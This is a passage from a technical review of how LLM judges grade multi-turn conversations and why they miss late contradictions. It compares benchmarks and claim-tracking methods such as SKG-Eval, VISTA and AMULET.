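The models came close to human performance at detecting uninterpretable replies and factual errors. They were worst at detecting a lack of empathy, a lack of common sense and irrelevant replies, with F1 scores below 0.4 even for the best models. All the models scored above 0.8 at identifying conversations without a given fault, but that is a weak result when faults are rare. If one conversation in ten has a fault, a judge that never flags anything scores 0.95.

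In one example, a user asks for recent data on global religious trends. The chatbot asks whether the user has seen any numbers but never provides any. Annotators rated the conversation 3.5 out of 5 because the question went unanswered. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave it a 5 and wrote that the replies had "addressed the user's questions". If that explanation reflects how the model reached its score, it failed to detect the missing answer, rather than detecting it and not deducting points.

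The judges in *MEDAL* also missed some faults and reported others that weren't there. They raised enough false alarms that Mendonça and colleagues expect judges to overestimate how common faults are. If the judges' only problem were a bias toward fluent text, they would mostly grade too generously. The recall figures may be too high, too, because the researchers used GPT-4.1 to select conversations with faults, so the sample contains mostly faults that a language model can detect.

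The study shows that judges miss faults that depend on understanding the exchange, but none of its eight categories is self-contradiction, so it doesn't cover late contradictions like the one in the dinner plan.

### Other explanations

High scores could come from lenient grading rather than a preference for fluent writing. In *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), a benchmark of how well models understand long dialogues, one of three judges gave scores 3 to 4 percentage points higher than the others, but the rankings hardly changed, with correlations of at least 0.98 between judges. Leniency could therefore explain the high average in Shil and Samui's comparison, but not the order of the models. It can't explain the results on group conversations, because there the judge compared two conversations instead of scoring them on a scale.

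Vague criteria are a better explanation there. "Overall preference" lets a judge decide what matters, and its standard may shift from one pair to the next. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that these shifts became much smaller when the judge wrote down its criteria once per question and applied them to every pair of answers. The good agreement in *Dialogue-SWEBench*, where each score had a definition, also fits this explanation. But the judges in *MEDAL* had the same guidelines as the annotators and still missed faults. In the 2024 study of GPT-3.5 conversations, one prompt gave an example of a contradiction, in which a speaker is flying to London for the first time and later mentions an earlier visit. With that prompt, GPT-4's correlation with the experts on coherence was only 0.17.

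Disagreement among people limits how well any judge can score, and it accounts for much of the low kappa on group conversations. But it can't explain why the judges chose the mixed conversations every time when people were evenly split. In *MEDAL*, people agreed only weakly about irrelevant replies, with a Krippendorff's alpha (a chance-corrected measure similar to kappa) between 0.26 and 0.45 depending on the language. They agreed more about lapses of common sense (0.42 to 0.66), yet the judges did badly on those too.

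Judges might also favour their own model family. GPT-5.2's perfect score for GPT-5.1 looks like an example, but the Llama and Gemini judges also preferred GPT-5.1 to models from their own families. *Hy-MultiTurn* found no significant family preference after adjusting for each judge's leniency and each model's ability. Its judges decided on individual items, which is probably less subjective than choosing a favourite conversation.

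So judges do prefer the style of certain models, at least in casual conversation and when nobody asks them about consistency. This preference doesn't show that good writing hides or excuses contradictions. In the benchmark by Tang and colleagues, the flawed reply had to match the tone and length of the replies around it, yet the 21 judges' ratings spanned nearly 1,200 Elo points. Judges therefore differ greatly in how well they handle faults in fluent text.

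## Why would a judge miss a conflict in the text it was given?

A history-aware judge that reads the dinner conversation has turn 2 and turn 12 in the same prompt, but it could still give the caterer's page full marks for several reasons. It may have too many statements to compare, use long text poorly, or have to answer before it can reason. Its instructions may not include checking for consistency. It may detect the conflict and score leniently anyway, or make the same mistake as the model it is grading. These causes need different remedies. For example, a better prompt would fix the missing instruction but do little for a judge that misreads the conversation just as the assistant did.

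### The size of the search

The number of possible conflicts grows much faster than the conversation. If each turn contains five claims, a conversation of t turns has n = 5t claims, which form n(n − 1) / 2 pairs.

| Turns | Claims | Pairs of claims | Pairs between the latest turn and earlier ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | 300 | 100 |
| 12 | 60 | 1,770 | 275 |
| 40 | 200 | 19,900 | 975 |

Going from 5 turns to 40 multiplies the number of pairs by 66, to 19,900, and only one of them may conflict. A judge that compared every pair and wrongly saw a conflict in one per thousand would raise about 20 false alarms in the long conversation, compared with 0.3 in the short one. To avoid these false alarms, it would have to be much surer before calling anything a contradiction, and it would then miss more of the real ones.

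Each token in a language model can draw on all the earlier ones at the same time, so the model doesn't go through the pairs one by one, and these counts don't measure its work. Most pairs also have nothing to do with each other. A person who reads about the buffet thinks of the room, not of the thank-you note. The counts matter mainly if the judge can't tell which few comparisons are worth making.

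There is some evidence that models do badly when an answer depends on many pairs. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-5 questions about long lists of entries. They adapted the questions from *Oolong* (2025), a benchmark for combining information from across a long text. When the answer depended on nearly every entry, GPT-5 scored 44 out of 100 on inputs of 131,000 tokens. When it depended on nearly every pair of entries, GPT-5 scored 0.1, although the inputs were only a quarter as long.

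The researchers then let GPT-5 write programs that cut the text into pieces and sent them to a smaller model. The score on pairs rose to 58, and to 76 when the smaller model could make further calls. So GPT-5 could do much of the task once it could split the text up. But the task is harder than a judge's in one respect, because GPT-5 had to list all the matching entries, while a judge only has to find one conflict. The inputs were also longer than most conversations.

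### Long inputs

Models get worse as inputs grow, as some of the open judges in *LongRM* did. In *Oolong*, the scores of leading models dropped considerably on inputs of up to 512,000 tokens, but few conversations are anywhere near that long.

A judge could still overlook a detail that the user mentions once in passing. *Hy-MultiTurn* tests this with models in the role of the assistant. In one dialogue, the user remarks in turn 2 that there is cat hair all over the couch. In turn 45, after a long stretch of unrelated chat, the user asks for ten pretty flowers for the home, such as lilies and roses. Lilies can kill cats, so the model needs to recall the earlier remark. On tasks of this kind, the best of 22 model configurations, GPT-5.5, scored 71%, and the weakest scored 19%.

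Forgetting is only part of the problem, because a model can recall a relevant fact without fully applying it. On a pet-safety task, Grok 4.5 recalled the cat and the fact that lilies were toxic to it, but still recommended other flowers that are poisonous to cats.

### The MultiChallenge experiment

The most informative experiment on these explanations is a side result from the benchmark that supplied Shil and Samui's longer conversations. In *MultiChallenge* (Sirdeshmukh, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025), each conversation ends with a user message, and the model under test writes the next reply. The conversations test whether the model:

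- keeps to an instruction from the first turn (instruction retention)
- uses a detail that the user mentioned earlier (inference memory)
- edits the right version of a document (version editing)
- stays consistent with its own earlier replies (self-coherence).

Language models drafted most of the conversations, and people edited them. The researchers kept a conversation only if at least three of six leading models failed on it. Human raters then graded the replies of all six models as pass or fail, and on average 23% passed.

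The researchers compared two ways of using a language model for this grading. In the first, the judge read the raw conversation, the reply, and general pass and fail criteria for the category. In the second, the judge answered a yes/no question that a person had written for that conversation and that could be answered from the final reply alone. In the inference memory example, the user mentions a girlfriend's nut allergy while looking for a restaurant and later asks for dessert recipes. The yes/no question is whether any of the recipes contains nuts.

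| Category | Replies that passed | Agreement with people, raw conversation | Agreement with people, item question | Failures caught from the raw conversation (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction retention | 29% | 44% | 92% | 22–37% |
| Inference memory | 21% | 38% | 95% | 21–29% |
| Version editing | 19% | 32% | 95% | 16–21% |
| Self-coherence | 25% | 31% | 94% | 8–12% |
| Overall | 23% | 37% | 94% | 18–26% |

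#### What 37% agreement implies

The paper doesn't give the judge's recall, but the agreement and the pass rate narrow it down. Let p be the share of replies that deserve to pass, s the share of those that the judge passes, and r the share of bad replies that it fails, which is its recall. Then

agreement = p × s + (1 − p) × r

A judge that fails every reply has s = 0 and r = 1, and with p at 0.234 it would agree with people about 77% of the time. A coin toss would agree 50% of the time. The judge that read the raw conversation did worse than either, so it must have passed many bad replies.

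If the judge passed every good reply, s is 1 and 0.373 = 0.234 + 0.766 × r. That makes r about 0.18, so the judge caught only 18% of the failures. If it failed some good replies, its recall must have been higher to produce the same agreement, but no higher than 26% as long as it was no more likely to pass a bad reply than a good one. The last column of the table gives this range for each category. Even a judge that failed every good reply would have caught only 49% of the bad ones at the same agreement.

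This estimate assumes that the paper's "alignment" means plain percent agreement and that the judge always returned a usable verdict. If the researchers counted unreadable answers as disagreements, the judge may have missed fewer failures than estimated. The paper also gives both 36% and 36.01% for the same experiment, which would put recall between 16% and 24%.

The human grades could be wrong, too. In *MultiChallenge Update* (Gupta and Siegel, 2026), the benchmark's maintainers revised 54 of the 273 tasks to make them less ambiguous. But ambiguity can't explain the result by itself. Even if the judge had disagreed with the raters on all 54 of those tasks, it would have agreed with them on only about 47% of the others.

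The self-coherence figure matters most here because that category covers contradictions. It comes from roughly 300 replies, so the true recall could be from near zero to about 20%. The judges were 2024 models, mainly GPT-4o, and current models would probably do better.

#### The effect of the item question

By the time the judge gets the question about nuts, a person has noticed the allergy, realised that it matters for dessert and turned it into a simple check. The judge no longer needs the conversation. It has less to read, nothing to search for and little room to be lenient. We therefore can't tell from the large improvement which of these changes helped most.

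Part of the 94% also comes from how the researchers chose the questions. They asked people to write questions that current models could answer, and left out conversations that didn't allow such questions. In 2026, Gupta and Siegel replaced the judge with Gemini 2.5 Pro and reported that agreement with people rose by more than 5 percentage points. That would raise 94% to about 99%, but they don't give the before and after figures.

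Length can't be the main cause if the judge missed most failures in the experiment's conversations, which averaged only 5 turns and 1,232 words, or about 1,600 tokens. The number of pairs of claims to compare can't be the main cause either, because 5 turns with five claims each give only 300 pairs.

### Narrow questions about long conversations

Judges can do well on much longer conversations when the question is narrow. Zhang, Nayyeri and colleagues (2026), in *ATOD*, generated 1,000 dialogues, averaging 27 turns, in which an assistant handles several errands at once, such as booking a flight and then a dinner that depends on the arrival time. One of the researchers reviewed 2,880 decisions that LLM judges made on 100 of the dialogues and agreed with 94.0% of the decisions.

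Agreement was 94.2% on changes in an errand's status, such as from pending to completed, and 96.8% on whether one errand depended on another. It fell to 81.6% on whether an unprompted suggestion by the assistant was useful, which is more a matter of opinion. A single reviewer checking existing verdicts may accept them too readily, so these figures could be somewhat high.

*Hy-MultiTurn* also breaks grading into small decisions. The judge receives one requirement at a time, such as leaving flowers toxic to cats off the list, along with notes on borderline cases, the reply and the full dialogue. Across 77,481 decisions, three judge models agreed 94.1% of the time, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters) of 0.835. The benchmark's dialogues have between 12 and 76 turns, so judges can reach consistent verdicts even with a long conversation in the prompt.

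This result measures agreement among the three models, not with people, so all three could be wrong together. The judges may also have made little use of the dialogue, because the requirement already contains the key fact. The result is still informative when compared with *MultiChallenge*, where judges were not given the key fact and did badly on conversations of 10 turns or fewer.

*ATOD* also provides a way to separate finding something in a conversation from judging it. Claude Sonnet 4 read whole dialogues and listed the user's goals and the status of each. The researchers then gave the same model a memory that recorded goals turn by turn.

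| Dialogues | Average turns | Goals found (F1), without memory | Goals found (F1), with memory | Correct status, without memory | Correct status, with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 17 | 79% | 92% | 93% | 92% |
| Complex | 34 | 76% | 86% | 84% | 84% |

The memory helped the model find more goals but made almost no difference to how accurately it judged the ones it found. This fits the idea that the model's main weakness was finding the goals. But status accuracy was lower on the complex dialogues with or without the memory, so finding the goals wasn't the only difficulty. Those dialogues are longer, and their goals depend on one another much more often. Claude Sonnet 4 also wrote the reference labels, which probably makes all of these scores too high.

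### Reasoning before the verdict

A judge that must answer immediately, like Shil and Samui's GPT-4o judge, which returns a single integer, cannot go back and compare statements. The evidence on whether reasoning would help varies with how much the judge has to work out for itself.

Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, found that reasoning effort made almost no difference on one task. Ten reasoning models graded 600 answers to very hard exam questions, using either low or medium effort. The judges were 96.5% accurate on average, and the setting changed accuracy by only about 0.1 percentage points. However, even the low setting involved some reasoning, and each judge received the verified correct answer, so it only had to compare two answers.

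Reasoning helps more when models have to find the relevant fact themselves. *Hy-MultiTurn* tested five models as assistants with reasoning switched on and off. On tasks like the one about the cat, reasoning raised their scores by 13 to 21 points. On tasks where the model should hold off on an action because its conditions hadn't been met, no model gained more than 3 points. *Oolong* found that extra reasoning effort helped on shorter inputs but made little difference beyond 64,000 tokens. Most conversations are much shorter than that.

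A judge looking for a late contradiction has much the same task as an assistant that must remember the cat, so reasoning would probably help the judge. But none of these experiments tested a judge on whole conversations with and without reasoning.

### Missing criteria and lenient scoring

If a rubric has no category for a type of error, the judge may notice the error but have nowhere to record it. In the food-ordering study, half of the problems that people found had no category. But in *MultiChallenge*, the judge's criteria for self-coherence stated that a reply fails if it contradicts earlier information, and the judge still agreed with people only 31% of the time in that category. In *RankJudge*, more detailed instructions about the flaws didn't bring Opus 4.7 up to the level of the better judges. A developer should ask about contradictions, but a general question may not be enough.

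Lenient scoring looks like a more promising explanation, because the judge in *MultiChallenge* must have passed most of the bad replies. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) found a similar pattern when language models checked feedback on 366 incorrect programs by high-school students. The models recognised more than 96% of valid feedback but less than 25% of invalid feedback. If the judge in *MultiChallenge* also passed 96% of the good replies, it caught about 19% of the bad ones.

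Judges aren't always lenient, though. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a judge graded answers to legal questions against the official answer. It passed only 3% of the wrong answers but rejected 15% of the correct ones, some because they were less specific than the official answer. By contrast, *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) cites research showing that judges give too much credit to wrong answers when they have no reference answer.

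*Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) shows a smaller difference of this kind within one study. GPT-5.4 graded a student-advice chatbot's answers on a scale from 0 to 2. Its average score was only 0.035 above the human average for whether the source text, which the judge could read, supported the answers, but 0.20 above for whether the answers were correct.

These results suggest that judges are often lenient because they haven't found the fault. Making such a judge stricter wouldn't help it find the contradiction, and might make it fail sound replies.

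#### Stricter prompts

Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that a more detailed prompt mostly changed the kind of error judges made, not the number. They define leniency as the share of a judge's errors in which it passes a wrong answer. Leniency was 81.3% with a minimal prompt and 52.4% with detailed instructions and examples, while accuracy barely changed. At an error rate of 3.5%, a judge makes about 21 errors on 600 answers. With the minimal prompt, it would wrongly pass about 17 answers and wrongly fail about 4. With the detailed prompt, it would wrongly pass about 11 and wrongly fail about 10.

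The choice of model mattered more than the prompt. On the items where nearly all the judges agreed, GPT-5.5 erred only by being too strict, and Gemini 3.7 Flash only by being too lenient. Replacing one judge with another of equal accuracy could therefore change the pass rate even if the conversations are no better or worse.

#### Correcting the scale

*MELISSA*, a framework for grading long interactions in parts, provides the strongest evidence that scoring habits matter. For 100 technical interviews conducted by AI, its developers used expert ratings to measure how far off the judge's scores were, then corrected the scores. This correction alone cut the error by more than half, and it allowed the small model GPT-4o-mini to do better than an uncorrected Claude 3.5. The developers conclude that the judges could tell good from bad but used the scale differently from the experts.

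Correcting a judge's scores for a constant bias can remove most of its average error even if the judge misses every contradiction. Suppose a judge scores 100 sessions and gives each one 2 points too many. In five of them, it also misses a contradiction that should lower the score by another 4 points. Its average error is (95 × 2 + 5 × 6) / 100 = 2.2 points. Subtracting 2 from every score reduces the average error to 0.2, an improvement of more than 90%, but the five contradictions still have no effect on the scores. The correction is worth making because it takes little effort, but it can't add information the judge missed.

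### Shared mistakes

Sirdeshmukh and colleagues suggest that models did badly as judges of the raw conversations because they are bad at the task themselves. GPT-4o passed only about 13% of the tests as an assistant.

One of their examples shows how this could happen. An assistant explains how to set up an e-reader and tells the user to register it after connecting to wifi. Later, the user says it's connected and asks whether the only thing left is to choose a book. Most of the models answered yes and left out the registration step. A judge that overlooks the same step will grade that reply as correct.

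The researchers chose which conversations to keep based on the failures of six models, including GPT-4o, which makes shared mistakes more likely. The test therefore concentrates on conversations that GPT-4o tends to fail, and GPT-4o would probably agree with people more often on ordinary ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed 41% of the tests, so it should be a much better judge if shared mistakes are the main cause. The researchers also tried Claude as the judge and reached the same conclusion, but they don't report its agreement with people separately. It would help to know whether each judge did worse on the conversations it had failed.

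A model that fails a task as an assistant can still be a useful judge if it is told what to check. In *Hy-MultiTurn*, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored only 34% on remembering passing details, but as a judge with the requirement in its prompt, it ranked the models almost exactly as the other two judges did. This suggests that the shared weakness is much more in realising that a fact matters than in checking a reply against it.

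Using several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. When Vaugrante and Hagendorff averaged three models' ratings of how positive or toxic a sentence was, the average deviation from human ratings fell by more than a third. But *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* points out that averaging can't remove an error that all the judges share, so it won't help if they all miss the registration step.

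### The likeliest explanation

The explanation best supported by the evidence is that judges often fail to identify, without a prompt, which earlier statement matters for the latest reply. This would explain why they did badly on conversations of 10 turns or fewer, even with criteria that mentioned contradictions, but did well once a person had written the relevant fact into the question. It would also explain why models make the same kind of mistake when they act as assistants. A judge that misses the connection tends to pass the reply, which looks like leniency.

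Long inputs and many claims probably make a conflict harder to find, and reasoning probably makes it easier, but the evidence for both comes mostly from other tasks. Missing criteria clearly caused problems in the food-ordering study, where the fix is simple. A badly calibrated scale affects average scores more than whether the judge finds a conflict.

A direct test would be to give the same judge the dinner conversation in several forms. If it catches the buffet when given only turns 2 and 12, but not when given all 12 turns, it can recognise the conflict but fails to find it in the full conversation. If it misses the buffet even with the two turns side by side, it fails to recognise that a narrow room rules out a buffet, and helping it find the relevant turns won't fix that. If it describes the conflict in its explanation but still gives the page 9 out of 10, the problem is the scoring.

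## Does checking each claim against earlier ones work better?

A judge that often fails to find the relevant earlier statement might do better with a list of everything the assistant has claimed so far. In the dinner conversation, the list would include the claim from turn 2 about the narrow room, and a program could retrieve it when turn 12 mentioned the room again. The judge would then compare two short claims instead of searching twelve turns. A weakness of this method is that a language model has to write the list.

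### How SKG-Eval works

Shil and Samui use a language model only to write the list, and leave the comparisons to fixed rules. SKG-Eval processes each turn as follows:

1. A small open model from Nvidia turns the text into claims with a subject, a relation and an object, such as "skipping breakfast / slows / metabolism". It also labels each claim, for example as one that allows a single value (a birthplace) or several.
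2. The program adds the claims to a graph. Subjects and objects are points, and relations are links stamped with the turn number. If a new subject's embedding has a cosine similarity of at least 0.80 with an existing point, the program treats the two as the same thing.
3. If the user's message contains a revision word such as "change", "replace", "switch" or "instead", the program leaves the claims that the user wants to revise out of this turn's comparisons.
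4. The program compares each new claim with older claims that share a subject or object. It runs the detectors below in order and stops at the first one that fires.
5. It gives the reply scores for relevance, consistency and logic, and by default weights them 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. The logic score is 1 minus the confidence of the strongest detection.
6. If the logic score is below 0.60, the program caps the turn's score at 0.40. The pass mark is 0.60.

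| Detector | When it fires | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | Only one relation contains a word like "not" or "never", and the objects are similar (above 0.40) | 0.95 |
| Opposites | The relations are a pair in a hand-made list, such as increase and decrease | 0.88 |
| Numbers | The relations are similar (above 0.70) and the numbers differ | 0.92 |
| Exclusive values | The relations nearly match (above 0.85), the objects differ, and only one value is possible | 0.60 or more |
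| Semantic drift | The relations are similar (above 0.60) and the objects are loosely related (0.10 to 0.75) | 0.45 or more |

Between running the opposites detector and the numbers detector, the program also drops pairs of claims that it classifies as impossible to compare, such as a fact and a piece of advice.

When a detector flags a pair of claims, the program reports both claims, the detector's name and its confidence. In one conversation, it reported that the assistant had said compound interest grows linearly and later said it grows exponentially. A person can check such a report in seconds, which isn't possible with only a score of 4 out of 5.

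### The breakfast example

Shil and Samui work through a four-turn conversation about nutrition. The table applies the stated rules to their component scores.

| Turn | Claim | Relevance | Consistency | Logic | Weighted score | After the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Skipping breakfast slows metabolism | 0.88 | 1 | 1 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| 2 | Skipping breakfast triggers conservation mode | 0.84 | 0.92 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
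| 3 | Carbohydrates are the preferred fuel source | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.705 | 0.40 |
| 4 | Skipping breakfast has no effect on metabolic rate | 0.80 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.615 | 0.40 |

In turn 4, the word "no" triggers the negation detector. The weighted score is 0.5 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.615, which is high enough to pass, so the reply fails only because of the cap.

Turn 3 is a harmless change of subject. Shil and Samui describe its logic score of 0.55 as a mild penalty and report that the turn passes. But 0.55 is below the limit of 0.60, so the cap should cut the score to 0.40 and fail the turn. A mild penalty is impossible for any detection, because every detector returns a confidence of at least 0.45, which keeps the logic score at or below 0.55 and triggers the cap.

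By the formal definition, the program shouldn't have compared turn 3 with any earlier claim, because none shares its subject or object. The logic score would then be 1 and the turn would score 0.84. The published rules therefore give 0.84 without a comparison or 0.40 with one, not 0.705.

The cap causes another problem in turn 4. The program excludes claims from any turn that scores below 0.40, to keep bad content out of later comparisons. Turn 4 scores exactly 0.40, so its claim stays in the graph. If the assistant returned to its original position in turn 5, the negation detector would flag a contradiction again and fail that reply too.

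The program scores the session by adding a trend term to an average that gives later turns more weight. The trend term is the slope of the scores multiplied by a quarter of the number of turns. With turn 3 at 0.705, the average is 0.71 and the slope is −0.19, which gives a session score of 0.53. Capping turn 3 lowers the session score to 0.42.

The trend term penalizes late contradictions but can reward early ones. Suppose a session has 20 replies that would each score 0.90, for a session score of 0.90. If the last reply contradicts an earlier one and its score drops to 0.40, the session score falls to 0.78. If the contradiction is in turn 2 instead, the session score rises to 0.91 because the conversation appears to improve.

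### Ablations and cost

Shil and Samui ran an ablation, removing or replacing individual parts of SKG-Eval to see how much each contributes. They report how each change affects its session-level correlation with human ratings on MultiChallenge, which is 0.74 for the full system.

| Change | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Replace the detectors with a trained contradiction classifier | 0.65 |
| Stop merging different names for the same thing | 0.67 |
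| Remove the labels for kinds of claim | 0.69 |
| Measure relevance from the user's message alone | 0.70 |
| Weight all turns equally | 0.70 |
| Remove the comparison with the opening turn | 0.71 |
| Keep the claims of low-scoring turns | 0.71 |
| Stop adjusting the trend term for length | 0.72 |

The detectors and the merging of names matter most in SKG-Eval, which fits the idea that the record helps. But even with the detectors replaced, SKG-Eval is slightly ahead of the history-aware GPT-4o judge, so some of its lead comes from elsewhere. One likely source is the reference answers that the full system compares replies with when they exist. Measuring relevance without them lowers the correlation by 0.04. The printed GPT-4o prompts contain no reference, so the judge probably didn't have these answers.

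Over 1,000 turns, SKG-Eval cost $0.71 in total and took 0.31 seconds per turn, while the history-aware judge cost $27.10 and took 1.40 seconds per turn. Most of that 38-fold difference in cost presumably comes from the judge's use of GPT-4o, a much more expensive model, rather than from SKG-Eval's record-keeping. The turn-only judge also uses GPT-4o, and it cost $12.40, 17 times as much as SKG-Eval, even though it doesn't reread the conversation either. Rereading the history only about doubled the judge's cost.

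Shil and Samui also point out that the rules always give the same score for the same claims, while GPT-4o's scores varied slightly between runs. But a conversation is only guaranteed to get the same score each time if the extractor produces the same claims from it.

### Hard cases

Small changes to the breakfast example can make the detectors miss a contradiction or report a false one. If turn 4 had said that skipping breakfast "has little effect on" metabolic rate, it would still conflict with turn 1, but "little" isn't on the list of negation words. The similarity between "metabolism" and "metabolic rate" is 0.88, too high for the exclusive-value and drift detectors, which need objects that differ. Unless the list of opposites included this pair of phrases, all the detectors would miss the contradiction. If turn 4 had instead said that skipping breakfast "does not speed up" metabolism,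 it would agree with turn 1, but the negation detector would report a contradiction with a confidence of 0.95 because only one of the relations contains "not" and the objects match.

Whether SKG-Eval catches the room conflict in the dinner plan depends on how its extractor words the claims. If the extractor writes "room / is not suitable for / buffet" for turn 2 and "room / suits / buffet" for turn 12, the negation detector catches the conflict. If it keeps the original "is too narrow for", the conflict will probably be missed, because that phrase has no negation word and probably no listed opposite. The almond tart conflict is even harder to detect, because a rule would have to include the fact that almonds are nuts. Shil and Samui acknowledge that SKG-Eval may miss implied contradictions that require world knowledge. Most of the subtle contradictions that Tang and colleagues plant are of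 this kind.

#### SKG-Eval's own probe

The drift detector may also have the opposite weakness, flagging claims that are compatible. Shil and Samui expect it to flag the probe session about washing dishes and sweeping the floor, and its published rule doesn't check whether two claims can both be true. The rule could also flag a menu that "includes soup" and later "includes salmon", since the relations are identical and the objects loosely related. They mention a guard for claims that can coexist, but leave it out of the published order of detectors.

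It is also unclear how the program could compare the two chores. It never uses "I" as a shared subject, because pronouns are too general, and the two sentences have no other term in common. The same problem applies to "I own 3 dogs" and "I own 1 dog". The detectors could compare either pair only if the extractor replaced "I" with something like "the user".

#### Errors in the list

Shil and Samui name imperfect extraction as the most common cause of failure, especially incomplete claims, but they don't give a count.

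An extractor could also erase a contradiction by correcting it. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (Yen, 2026) tested this with Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, on biographies of famous people in which one year had been changed. When the model was instructed to correct mistakes, 4.3% of its claims contradicted the text. With neutral instructions, 0.2% did, and only one of the three flagged claims was a real case of the model overriding the text. SKG-Eval instructs its extractor not to infer anything, so this kind of error is probably rare.

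Broken claims may be a bigger risk. With a standard few-shot prompt that processes one sentence at a time, nine of the ten claims that Yen's automatic check flagged had other mistakes. Most of these were fragments, such as "Louis, Missouri, was an influential poet".

A claim can also be accurate but leave out a condition that matters. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) gives the example that France had 64.5 million people in 2026, excluding its overseas departments. A plain subject-relation-object claim keeps the number but has no place for the year or the exclusion. If an assistant later gave the figure including the overseas departments, SKG-Eval's number detector would report a contradiction. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) adds that a missing condition may become apparent only after the check has gone wrong.

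Liu and colleagues attach such conditions to the claim as separate qualifiers, which a checker can mark right or wrong one by one. With the largest Qwen3.5 model, the resulting scores on 157 biographies had a correlation of 0.893 with human scores, compared with 0.892 for plain claims. With GPT-OSS 120B, the improvement was larger, from 0.855 to 0.908. These tests checked facts against Wikipedia, so they don't show how many false contradictions the qualifiers would prevent in a conversation. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) instead proposes, for fact-checking, scoring the extracted pieces again with the full claim in view.

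### VISTA

*VISTA* (Lewis, Perrault and colleagues, 2025) also splits replies into claims, but uses a language model to compare them. For each assistant turn, the model lists the claims, using the earlier conversation to work out what words like "it" refer to. It then checks each claim against a reference document and a list of claims from earlier turns. It labels each claim it can't verify as contradicted, lacking evidence, a matter of opinion or experience, or an admission of not knowing. It adds verified claims and opinions to the list for later turns.

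On four sets of conversations based on documents, VISTA usually detected unsupported replies better than a plain LLM judge. With DeepSeek-V3 on the largest set, VISTA was right 82% of the time and the plain judge 55%. VISTA's accuracy there was the same without the list of earlier claims, but it fell to 70% without the worked examples in its prompt, which the plain judge didn't have.

Those conversations contain few contradictions, so Lewis and colleagues ran a separate test on 250 dialogues in which a reply contradicts an earlier one and 250 without such a contradiction. They tested VISTA in its normal form, where the checker sees only the claims, and in a version where the checker also sees the full dialogue. The false alarm rates below follow from the published precision and recall.

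| Model | Claims only: recall | False alarms | Claims and dialogue: recall | False alarms | Plain judge: recall | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 15% | 7% | 86% | 14% | 87% | 8% |
| GPT-4o | 62% | 9% | 83% | 19% | 64% | 7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 21% | 1% | 61% | 7% | 52% | 8% |
| Qwen3 32B | 53% | 22% | 78% | 30% | 75% | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1% | 0% | 31% | 15% | 94% | 88% |

Restoring the dialogue raised F1 for every model, with gains ranging from 9 points for GPT-4o to 61 points for GPT-5. So splitting a conversation into claims can hide a conflict. In one example, the assistant's brother lives out of town in one claim and in the city in another. Taken alone, the claims could be about two brothers, but the conversation makes clear there is only one.

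VISTA's prompt may account for part of the low recall. It defines a contradicted claim as one that the reference document contradicts, and this test had no documents. It also has a separate category for personal experiences, and a model may put a claim about a brother there. A prompt written for contradictions between turns might have done better with the claims alone.

The list of earlier commitments still helped when the checker had the dialogue too. Removing it lowered F1 by 23 points for DeepSeek-V3 and 24 for Llama, but by only 1 for GPT-5. Weaker models seem to need the list, while GPT-5 could mostly find the commitments in the text. With GPT-5, the plain judge did slightly better than the full claim-checking process, catching as many contradictions with fewer false alarms.

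With its default list, VISTA could also miss the contradiction in turn 12 of the dinner conversation. The list leaves out claims that lack evidence, and there is no document about the hall. If the model classifies the remark about the narrow room as lacking evidence, the remark will not be on the list to compare with turn 12.

### Full transcripts and extracts

Panda (2026), in *TWIST*, ran a similar test on much longer conversations, of 369 to 689 messages. The task was to decide whether a short draft message contradicts anything in the conversation. There were 38 contradictory drafts, 61 ordinary consistent ones and 62 consistent ones that look contradictory, for example because they acknowledge a change of mind. The test included a memory system that stores facts from conversations, sold by Panda's employer, MindTwin.

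| Checker and what it read | Contradictions caught | False alarms, ordinary drafts | False alarms, lookalikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, full transcript | 95% | 5% | 8% |
| Claude, retrieved material | 92% | 10% | 26% |
| Claude, only the relevant messages | 100% | 18% | 50% |
| GPT-4o, full transcript | 95% | 26% | 63% |
| MindTwin's system | 42% | 0% | 2% |

Claude did best overall with the full transcript. When it saw only the messages relevant to the draft, it caught every contradiction but also rejected half of the lookalikes. Missing context led to false alarms here, whereas in Lewis and colleagues' test it mostly led to missed conflicts. Gemini was less affected, with false alarms on 13% of lookalikes when it saw only the relevant messages and 10% when it saw the full transcript.

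MindTwin's system, which runs on GPT-4o, rarely raised a false alarm but missed more than half of the contradictions. Its recall varied between 32% and 42% when Panda rebuilt its memory from the same conversations. Results from any method that relies on extracted facts, including SKG-Eval, could vary in the same way, even if the method's later steps are repeatable.

The test is easier than grading a whole conversation because the checker knows which message to examine. The wording of the contradictory drafts must also have hinted at the answer, because GPT-4o flagged 71% of them without seeing any of the conversation. With only 38 contradictory drafts, Claude's true recall with the full transcript could be anywhere from 83% to 99%.

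### Amulet

*AMULET* (Ramnath, Mudgil and colleagues, 2025) has the judge analyse what each message does (its "dialogue acts") and how well the replies follow the norms of conversation, rather than record claims. For example, "Okay thanks. And what are some typical forms required?" contains positive feedback, thanks and a question. The norms are based on the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims, which include being truthful, relevant and clear and giving the right amount of information.

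GPT-4o had to pick the better of two final replies in conversations with at least four user messages. It judged each pair in both orders and got credit only if it was right both times.

| Method | Anthropic helpfulness data | WildFeedback | Nectar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain judge | 55.7% | 75.1% | 75.8% |
| Dialogue acts | 59.8% | 72.7% | 76.9% |
| Maxims | 49.8% | 62.2% | 69.9% |
| Dialogue acts, then maxims if tied | 62.6% | 76.9% | 79.1% |

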